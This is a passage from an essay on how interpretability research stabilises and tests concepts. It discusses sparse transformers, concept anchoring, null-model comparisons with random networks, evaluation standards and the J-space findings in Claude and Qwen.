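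Holding the unused nodes at their average values is a fairly lenient test. A stricter test replaces each node's value with its value on some other text. In early experiments, the team found this test much harder to satisfy, and they say the circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. Some nodes with a clear meaning on their task also responded to other things in the training data.

### Bridges to a dense model

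Gao and colleagues hope to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained four-layer dense model. They added a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge is a pair of simple maps that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewarded accurate translation, and it also rewarded matching the dense model's original output in hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other.

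The team then chose a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. On a string with double marks, they set the channel to the value it would have had with single marks and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon worked less well.

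Here the sparse model is a substitute, like the transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, so it too may compute differently from the original. The steering results show that the translated change can control the dense model, but not that the dense model normally reaches its answer through a circuit like the sparse one. Makelov and colleagues' objection to patching also applies, because a change can act through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use.

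### Putting red in a chosen place

Training can also determine in advance where a network represents a concept. Fraser and Wielopolski tried this with colours in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025; ICLR 2026 workshop). Their network compresses a colour's red, green and blue values into four or five numbers, scales these to form a vector of length 1, and reconstructs the colour from that vector. The researchers wanted red to lie along the first axis, v = (1, 0, 0, 0).

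The training loss adds up three terms, with adjustable weights:

- Reconstruction: the squared error between the original colour and the rebuilt one.
- Separation: the average of (z · z′)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of colours, where z and z′ are their positions inside the network. Two colours with a similarity of 0.99 contribute 0.37, while two with a similarity of 0.9 contribute almost nothing, so the term only pushes apart colours that are nearly on top of each other.
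- Anchor: 1 − z · v, which applies only to examples labelled red. A red example at (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) costs 0.2, and one at v costs nothing.

About 83 of the 96,064 training examples carried the red label, and the labels were deliberately unreliable. The colours still formed the intended arrangement in all 60 training runs.

The researchers then tried to remove red in two ways. While the network runs, suppression subtracts the part of z that lies along v, so (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0.6, 0, 0). Pure red becomes a list of zeros, and if the network then outputs a middle grey, the error should be (0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) / 3 = 0.25. Weight ablation permanently deletes the weights that write to and read from the first axis. It acts before the network scales the numbers to length 1, so whatever is left is scaled up to full length and produces a more or less arbitrary colour, with an expected error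 of 1/3.

| Training | Intervention | Added error for red | Added error for cyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor only | Suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Anchor only | Weight ablation | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Anchor and repulsion | Suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Anchor and repulsion | Weight ablation | 0.34 | 0.00 |

In the first version, weight ablation destroyed cyan along with red, because the network had apparently placed cyan, the opposite of red, at the other end of the same axis. The anchor term attracts red to the axis but doesn't keep other colours away. (The published formula for suppression should affect cyan too, so the experiment presumably left negative values unchanged.) In the second version, extra terms pushed all colours off the red axis early in training, before the anchor pulled red back. Ablation then removed red and left the other tested colours intact.

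These figures come from networks that Fraser and Wielopolski selected. For each experiment, they picked the run with the most selective intervention among those with the best trade-offs. They measured selectivity by how closely the damage to each colour followed its similarity to red, where 1 is a perfect fit. On a slide about the paper, they give 0.37 for ablation without repulsion and 0.98 with it, but the average over all 60 runs with repulsion was 0.86, with a spread of 0.15.

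### The information may also be elsewhere

The post *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* cites the Golden Gate Bridge latents as motivation. Even if suppressing such latents stops a model from mentioning the bridge, the model may have other bridge latents that nobody has found. Anchoring is meant to remove that doubt by giving the concept a known place.

The colour network is an unusually favourable case for this. All its information about a colour has to pass through four or five numbers. A four-number vector of fixed length has just enough freedom to store three colour values, so there is little room for a second copy of "red". A transformer has thousands of dimensions, several layers, and attention heads that can fetch information from other tokens. The anchor term rewards the model for putting a concept in the chosen place but does not penalise it for also keeping the concept elsewhere.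 The researchers list this kind of bypass as an open question and had not yet tested the method in a transformer.

The worry has some support. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2, backup heads took over, which nobody had trained the model to have. A direct test would delete an anchored concept from a transformer and check whether a newly trained network can still recover it from the remaining activations. Fraser and Wielopolski point out that even in the colour network, deleted colours may leave a trace, because their activations are unusually small before the network rescales them.

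Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, represents such leftovers explicitly. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the model splits its internal representation into about 33,000 concepts supervised during training, about 100,000 that the model formed on its own, and a residual for whatever remains. The company labels the model's own concepts by looking at the tokens they promote most strongly, and reports one for British spellings and one for broken Unicode characters. On the company's measure of coherence, supervised concepts mostly score between 0.35 and 0.45 and the model's own between 0.20 and 0.30. However, a language model rated both groups about equally crisp.

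These are the company's own results about how tidy the concepts look, and they do not establish how much of the model's behaviour depends on the concepts and how much passes through the residual. For example, if much of the information about deception went through the residual, switching off every concept with that label would not remove it. Guide Labs compares its concepts with randomly chosen neuron directions from three other models, and those directions seemed to follow no pattern. Sparse autoencoder latents from those models would have been a fairer comparison, because researchers also train autoencoders to find interpretable directions.

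### From finding a feature to specifying one

Guide Labs argues that methods applied after training cannot fully resolve an ambiguity, because nothing in the activations singles out one decomposition. Building the concepts in resolves it, but partly by changing what "feature" means. When Bricken and colleagues said that a language model had a feature for Arabic script, they were reporting a finding that could have been wrong. In an anchored network, the designers decide before training that the first axis will represent red. Finding red on that axis after successful training confirms that the anchoring worked, but is little evidence of how networks represent colours without it.

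The same experiment can still produce discoveries about things nobody specified. The anchor and the labels do not specify how much suppressing red should impair orange, yet in the selected network the damage to each colour closely followed the square of its similarity to red. The method's simple geometry predicts this relationship, so the discovery is modest, but the measurement could have come out differently. The model's own concepts in Steerling-8B are also findings, and they need the same evidence as any other latent.

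Specifying a feature also shifts the problem of determining what it represents from the network to the labels. For colours, a formula decides which examples count as red. For language, Fraser and Wielopolski suggest labelling whole passages automatically or by their source. If most of the passages labelled as deceptive came from a few websites, the anchored direction might represent the style of those websites. Researchers would then know where the feature was but not what it represented, which is the problem Landau and Keren describe for correlations in general.

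### What could carry over to ordinary models

A method that works on models built to have known parts may fail on ordinary models. Regnault similarly found that mercury thermometers that agree in boiling water can disagree at much higher temperatures. How far the method's results generalize depends on the claim.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues argue that a method which cannot find the circuit in their small models will not give faithful results in large language models either. This is reasonable if the method fails because of something that large models share, such as several components working together, but not if it fails because of the unusually small gradients.

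A method's success on a built model is evidence that it will work on ordinary models only if the built model includes whatever makes ordinary models difficult. Each InterpBench model performs one task, and InterpBench acknowledges that its models have too few features to test sparse autoencoders meaningfully. InterpBench did check how realistic its models are by running ACDC on ordinary transformers trained for the same tasks. In 11 randomly chosen cases, the accuracy left after removing the parts ACDC rejected tracked the ordinary models more closely for InterpBench than for Tracr. But those ordinary models were just as small and specialised, so the check does not show that InterpBench models are realistic stand-ins for a chatbot.

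Claims about mechanisms need predictions that also hold in models that were not built or trained to have known parts. The best example so far is the bracket circuit. Gao and colleagues predicted from the sparse model that long nested lists should cause errors, and dense models of similar ability made the same errors, although nobody had trained them to imitate the sparse one. This is good evidence that the weakness is not specific to sparse training, but weaker evidence that the models share a circuit, because a different mechanism could cause the same errors. To test for a shared circuit, researchers could look in the dense models for a signal that averages the brackets and check whether restoring its strength corrects the errors.

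Sparse and dense models also tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different seeds. Gao and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that the two kinds behave alike. They think the same circuit patterns plausibly occur in both, which is a version of the universality claim Olah and colleagues made in 2020. But some tokens are hard to predict by any method, so the two kinds would probably make similar errors anyway.

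*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers one at a time. They could not do the same for dense models, including Pythia-70M, which served as a control. Researchers can therefore talk about what a single weight means in a sparse transformer, but not in a comparable way for a dense one. The paper proposes finding another way to divide a dense model's weights into interpretable parts, but nobody has yet established what that division is.

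## Concept stabilisation or hypothesis testing

The history of electricity and neuroscience suggested four questions to ask about a new term. The table applies them to six terms from research on neural networks.

| Term | Does a second procedure pick out the same thing? | Does it survive a new instrument or setting? | Does it support regularities outside its definition? | Do researchers revise it for stated reasons? |
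|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detector | Yes, the weights agree with the responses to drawn curves | Mostly, from neurons to latents | Yes, later neurons build circles from curves | Yes, the family grew |
| Induction head | Yes, in small models | Yes, but cut-offs vary | Yes for copying, less for few-shot learning | Yes, the test stayed and the claimed role shrank |
| Circuit for indirect objects | For some heads | Poorly, it changes with the ablation and the prompts | Yes, repeating "Mary" causes errors | Partly, critics ask for stated conditions |
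| Autoencoder latent | For some latents | Often not, across seeds and sizes | For some, such as Arabic script | Yes, some now claim only a useful decomposition |
| "Texas" group in the Dallas graph | Partly, through neurons in another model | Partly, on similar prompts | Yes, swapping in California gives "Sacramento" | Too early to say |
| Anchored "red" | Its makers chose its place in advance | Unknown for transformers | Yes, damage to other colours follows their similarity to red | Yes, after ablation harmed cyan |

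Narrow terms have become more stable than the broad ones they fall under, and "curve detector" and "induction head" are the most stable. Anyone can look for curve detectors in a new network by showing it drawn arcs, or for induction heads by giving it repeated random tokens, without knowing which neurons or heads the original researchers found. No such test exists for "feature" or "circuit" in general, because researchers first have to decide whether to look for neurons, directions or latents, and which ablation to use.

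Readers may disagree with the last column. One can read Olah and colleagues' move from neurons to directions as revising a concept for a good reason or as protecting a hypothesis from a counterexample. The choice between these readings depends on whether exploratory experiments should test claims or supply the concepts needed to state them.

### Three standards for claims

People who favour testing want every claim about a network's internals to run the risk of being wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose three standards:

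- Falsifiability: a test or intervention could in principle show that the claim is false.
- Reproducibility: the method identifies the same mechanism in repeated runs and after small changes.
- Predictivity: the claim implies what will happen under conditions that nobody has examined yet.

An invented translation model shows why they want the third. To translate "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, the model has to give the doctor a gender, and it outputs the masculine "El doctor". Suppose a single neuron controls the gender, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could then represent doctors or men, and only the first reading implies that the model infers gender from profession. Both readings fit the training data, however often researchers repeat the analysis. A new sentence about a female doctor would distinguish them, because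 the neuron should be active if it represents doctors and inactive if it represents men.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods by these standards, including two not yet discussed here, concept bottleneck models and probing. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have labelled and then bases its answer on them. Probing means training a simple classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a model's activations.

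| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three standards. The ratings are coarse, though, because each one covers a whole family of methods. The "no" for sparse autoencoders fits the low overlap between runs in Llama 3 8B, but not the much higher overlap in GPT-2 small.

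Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi's 2025 criteria for good mechanistic explanations also require falsifiability. This requirement is older than the current methods. In a 2020 critique cited by Lee and colleagues, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued that many visualisations help researchers build intuitions without committing them to any claim an experiment could refute. The objection to using feature visualisation as a test of intelligibility is similar.

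### A dead salmon and a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using an analysis that was common at the time, they found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotional situations. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

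The equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which cannot have learned anything. *Dead Salmons* recommends applying the same method to the trained network and to many randomised copies, then computing

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of randomised copies)

With 20 copies, p is 1/21 ≈ 0.048 if none of them matches the trained network and 2/21 ≈ 0.095 if one does. A small p means the result would be unusual for a random network.

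*Dead Salmons* tries this on three claims about what probes can read from a model, using 100 randomised copies each time:

- Sentiment. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing. No layer did significantly better than the random copies.
- Parts of speech. Probes on BERT beat a simple baseline, but only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.
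- Geography. In Pythia-160M, a probe on the token embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of named places. After random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

The random copies do well because much of the information is already in the words, as it was in the random transformers that Heap and colleagues studied, and a probe can learn which words go with which label. Good probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that training produced a representation of sentiment, although these results do not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. The geographical claim still holds, but the later layers contribute less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

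The wider proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers first state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure errors. For a circuit, they might allow any subgraph and ask what the model outputs when they ablate everything outside it. The best explanation is the one with the smallest average error. Researchers should report that error and the uncertainty of the estimate, and if several explanations do equally well, they should report all of them.

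### What a test takes for granted

This proposal makes the search for an explanation objective only after someone has chosen the permitted kinds of explanation, which is partly a choice of concepts. A researcher who allows only combinations of autoencoder latents has already decided what the explanation can be about, and the statistics cannot establish that those latents were a good choice. A large remaining error would show that they were a bad choice, but a small error would not rule out other good choices.

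The probe experiments avoid this difficulty because they use concepts that were already defined, such as latitude in geography and the parts of speech in grammar. Researchers who test a "deception" latent have no such definition to rely on. If steering along the latent fails to make a model deceive, the hypothesis that the latent controls deception may be false, or the latent may never have represented deception. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a genuinely falsifiable claim about the cause of a fault needs "a stable causal unit".

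This gives an argument for judging early experiments by whether they supply such units. The argument applies the accounts of Steinle and Haueis to neural networks, and no existing camp has explicitly adopted it. On this view, an exploratory experiment succeeds if other researchers can afterwards identify the same thing and ask questions about it that they could not have stated before. *Curve Detectors* succeeded by this standard, even though nobody has settled how universal curve detectors are. So did the work on induction heads, because later researchers could use its behavioural test to challenge claims about the heads' role.

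A dispute described by Lan and colleagues also fits this view. Two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third paper placed both in a single framework and found that each was partly right, but that their different methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues use the case to argue for better auditing. It also suggests that further tests of either explanation within its own framework might not have resolved the conflict, because the two groups first needed a common way to describe their findings.

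There are two good replies. One is that stability is not enough, since caloric was also a stable concept, and feature absorption could recur in every training run. The other is that checking whether a concept is stable is itself a test, because it involves claims that could be false, such as that two procedures pick out the same attention heads or that a latent will reappear with another seed.

The second reply narrows the dispute to what to conclude from unfavourable results, since both sides want experiments that could produce them. When neurons proved to have several meanings, a strict tester would have counted this against the claim that features are the units of networks, while someone concerned with concepts would have asked whether a better definition was available. The new definition, which treats features as directions, began to prove useful only when autoencoders separated the meanings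 mixed in some neurons.

That took several years, which is a weakness of stabilisation as a standard. A reviewer judging a paper now cannot wait to see whether its terms last, but can check whether it reports a comparison with random networks.

### Exploration first, tests later

Perhaps the two standards apply at different times. *Dead Salmons* allows for this by stating that its framework "is not meant for exploratory work", which generates hypotheses instead of testing them. Lan and colleagues think it was good for a new field to begin flexibly, since nobody yet knew what good practice was. They believe researchers now have enough experience, after years of results, to start setting standards for experiments.

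Deciding when a study must meet those standards is harder. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) bases the decision on a paper's language, arguing that a paper that makes causal claims should state the assumptions under which its experiments support them. The position paper reports that none of the ten papers in its main audit had a section for these assumptions, though only one person coded the papers and the sample was not random. Papers that only describe what they found are exempt, so researchers can avoid the requirement by using descriptive verbs instead of causal ones.

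Readers may also ignore the distinction, as some later papers did with the preliminary evidence about induction heads. A label such as "deception feature" makes this more likely because it sounds like a finding even when the researchers who chose it were only exploring.

It seems better to apply the stages to individual terms than to the field as a whole. "Induction head" has had an agreed test since 2022, so researchers can reasonably demand strict tests of claims about what such heads do. Someone who finds an unfamiliar structure in a network next year will still need room to explore, however mature the field is. That exploration can include a comparison with a random network, which takes little work and could keep researchers from naming something that training did not produce.

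### Judging by usefulness

A different view is that interpretability should be judged by what people can do with it. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which aims at safety interventions and measures progress on proxy tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) is a set of invited responses to research from Anthropic. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, judges a new technique by whether it would help explain why a model did something suspicious. He expects it to miss important things and raise false alarms, but thinks it is worth having if it sometimes suggests an explanation that investigators had not considered. He thinks it is less useful for confirming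 such explanations.

The sparse transformers of Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI are closer to the ambitious programme. They need far more computation than dense models of similar ability, so they would be a poor choice if the aim were simply to improve a product, but they let researchers follow some circuits through individual weights. The standard for a useful concept therefore differs between the two programmes. A direction that only roughly matches what the model uses can be useful for Nanda's purpose, but for Gao's it leaves part of the mechanism unexplained.

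Practical success is a valuable check because researchers cannot easily produce it by choosing attractive examples. Lee and colleagues describe a system called Sieve, which improved a model's code by strengthening latents for regular expressions (patterns used to search text) only on the examples that needed them. They also describe a latent for refusing requests, which researchers found in conversations but which did not carry over to ordinary web text. Success in one setting can therefore mislead researchers about how widely a concept applies.

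Usefulness alone also doesn't distinguish good concepts from arbitrary ones, since Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders with random parts worked about as well as trained ones for editing a model's knowledge. *Dead Salmons* argues more generally that even a practical benchmark needs a null model and a measure of uncertainty. Researchers who accept usefulness as the goal still have to test whether the concept caused the success.

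### Which problems the standards would reveal

Several groups have proposed more detailed lists of checks. *Case Study: SAE Features*, a page on the website Mechanistic Validity, applies 27 criteria from fields such as neuroscience, pharmacology and measurement theory to the latents of sparse autoencoders. The only criterion clearly met is stating what kind of claim is being made. The page identifies three main gaps: whether another method finds the same features, whether another training run does, and whether a different label would fit as well. Another of its criticisms is that researchers often label a latent from the examples that activate it most strongly and then cite the same examples as evidence for the label.

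The page's verdicts are meant for typical cases, and they are too harsh for some of the best ones. Its claim that the evidence covers only the strongest activations does not fit Bricken and colleagues' work, which sampled the whole range. Its claim that a result cannot be valid unless the instrument produces it twice also has an exception. In one case with Song and colleagues' artificial data, two runs recovered the true features closely but agreed less well with each other.

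Lan and colleagues advise varying the prompts in patching experiments. For sparse autoencoders, they advise checking whether a latent fires on all the cases its label covers, and whether absorption explains any failures. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating claims on five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability.

The table pairs these kinds of checks with problems from the cases. The pairings are inferences, because the proposals were not written for these examples.

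| Problem | Check that would reveal it | Check that could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A latent for "starts with S" stays silent on "short" | Testing every kind of word the label covers | Repeating the training run |
| A latent has a clear label but reflects the input text, not training | Running the analysis on a randomised model | Rating how interpretable latents are |
| A reduced circuit for indirect objects leaves out the backup heads | Completeness | Faithfulness |
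| A retrained autoencoder finds different latents | Stability across seeds | One successful steering experiment |
| Two readings of the same XOR neurons fit all ordinary inputs | Comparing rival explanations under interventions | Repeating the analysis |
| A circuit's score depends on the ablation | Trying several ablations and reporting each | A single causal test |

No single check reveals all six problems. Reproducing a result helps rule out chance variation, but it does not reveal an error that the method makes every time. The checks also differ in how much they assume. To test whether a latent fires on every word that starts with S, researchers need a list of such words. To test whether a latent fires on deception, they would first have to decide which texts count as deceptive, so the check depends on the stable concept it is supposed to support.

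Most of these standards apply to a claim at one moment, but researchers revise concepts over years. Lan and colleagues come closest to covering revision by proposing a public platform where people could attach replications, failed attempts and criticisms to existing papers and update them at any time. This record would show whether a term's meaning changed because of evidence or drifted without it. They also warn against treating any guideline as a definitive test, because passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

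### Can an AI agent find the concept again?

AI agents now carry out and review some interpretability research, which offers a new way to check whether a description is precise enough. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that reviews a study by running its code as well as reading the written account. The system evaluated 30 pieces of research by people and AI agents. Each had to include a report that linked its claims to evidence, along with the resources needed to check how the researchers had reached those claims.

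Having an agent rerun the original code can expose a claim that the code does not support, but it is a weak test of a concept. If the code specifies the head in layer 5 that the researchers studied, the agent will find the same head even if the written definition is useless. To show that the concept can be found again, the agent would have to apply the definition to a different model, without the original code.

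Earlier experiments tested part of this ability by having language models use written descriptions to predict a latent's activity or to pick the right latent out of five. Picking one out of five is much easier than finding it among millions, and the candidates came from an existing autoencoder. The results show that descriptions contain information about latents, but not that a description alone is enough to find the same thing in another model.

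Researchers could use agents to run a stricter experiment with fairly little effort. They could give the definition of an induction head to 20 agents working separately, and measure how far the heads they select overlap. Disagreement would probably reveal details missing from the definition, such as the cut-off for the prefix-matching score. To find "the deception feature", the agents would also have to choose an autoencoder, its size and a set of deceptive texts, so a low overlap would be less surprising.

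### J-space as a test case

The recent concept of "J-space" shows how the two standards work without hindsight. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly from experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compare it to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which most brain processing is unconscious, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where many other processes can use it.

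They find J-space with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

1. Take the residual stream at a middle layer and calculate how a tiny change there would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones.
2. Average this effect over token positions and a thousand prompts.
3. Combine the average with the weights that turn the final layer into scores for words. This gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at the middle layer.

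An activation far along the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to output "soccer" at some point. The averaging is meant to separate what the model is generally disposed to output from what it happens to output in one context.

There are more of these directions than dimensions, so they might describe any activation if there were no limit on how many could be combined. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of points reachable by adding positive amounts of at most k directions. They usually set k to 25 or less and call the choice "somewhat arbitrary". This choice can affect whether some information lies outside J-space. For example, in a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), J-space consists of two half-lines if k is 1. The nearest point in it to (3, 1) is then (3, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1). If k is 2, J-space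 is the whole quarter of the plane between the half-lines, which includes (3, 1).

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-lens just before the model answered. When they replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said "Rugby". They acknowledge that this result follows partly from their method, because they had chosen the directions for their effect on words.

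In a more demanding experiment, the researchers divided the model's representation of a concept into a part inside J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped concepts using that part, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the remainder. The remainder's small effect disappeared when they prevented it from changing J-space at later layers.

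### How J-space does on both standards

J-space shows good early signs of stabilising as a concept. It is defined by its effect on what the model says, but it also supports generalisations about reasoning. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, the model gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" but continued the passage in Spanish. The definition of J-space alone does not imply that a swap should change the model's answers about the language without changing the language it writes in.

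A second group found similar results in another model. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia used an advance draft of the paper to build a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on the model's reports, and instructions to hold something in mind worked moderately well. The layers divided into bands, as in Claude, but less cleanly. Nanda considers the core claims replicated. Some difference in results was to be expected because his group used different prompts and far fewer of them.

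His commentary also distinguishes the J-lens, which is a technique, from J-space, which is the set of points it defines, and from the "cognitive space", which is whatever the model uses to store its intermediate steps. J-space only approximates the cognitive space. For example, the J-lens gives directions only to single tokens, so it may miss a concept that takes several tokens to write. Using one name for all three would repeat the confusion between a latent and a feature.

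The comparison with the brain is less secure. In the same set of responses, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, pointed out that information enters the human workspace in an all-or-nothing way, which the draft had not shown for J-space. They also thought 25 concepts at once was high, since estimates for human working memory are usually three or four. Gurnee and colleagues then added analyses in which J-space settled quickly on one reading of ambiguous evidence, and in which its many tokens formed only about six coherent ideas. They revised the draft for stated reasons, though the new results also bring J-space closer to the theory that inspired its name.

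The record is more mixed by the standard of testing. The experiment with the two parts of a concept is good evidence because it could have produced the opposite result. However, it compared interventions of equal size. In a real concept vector, the part inside J-space is only about a quarter as long as the whole, so the figures of 59% and 5% show how effective each part is for its size, not how much each normally contributes.

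Nanda also considers a rival explanation for how models answer questions that seem to need two steps, such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might identify France and then look up its capital, or it might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city and arrive at Paris in one step. If the one-step account were right, swapping France for another country should work about as well as swapping Paris for another capital. In Claude, swapping the country worked considerably better in the relevant layers, which favours two steps. In Qwen, swapping the capital always worked better, which Nanda attributes to the set of facts his group used.

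The two standards lead to different responses to the Qwen result. A strict tester would record that a prediction failed in the second model examined, and would not accept a later explanation until someone had tested it. Someone trying to stabilise the concept would treat the failure as a reason to find out which models and questions "J-space" applies to. A harder set of two-step questions would help both. If swapping the answer still worked better, researchers would have to give up the claim about intermediate steps for Qwen or say more precisely what J-space is supposed to contain.
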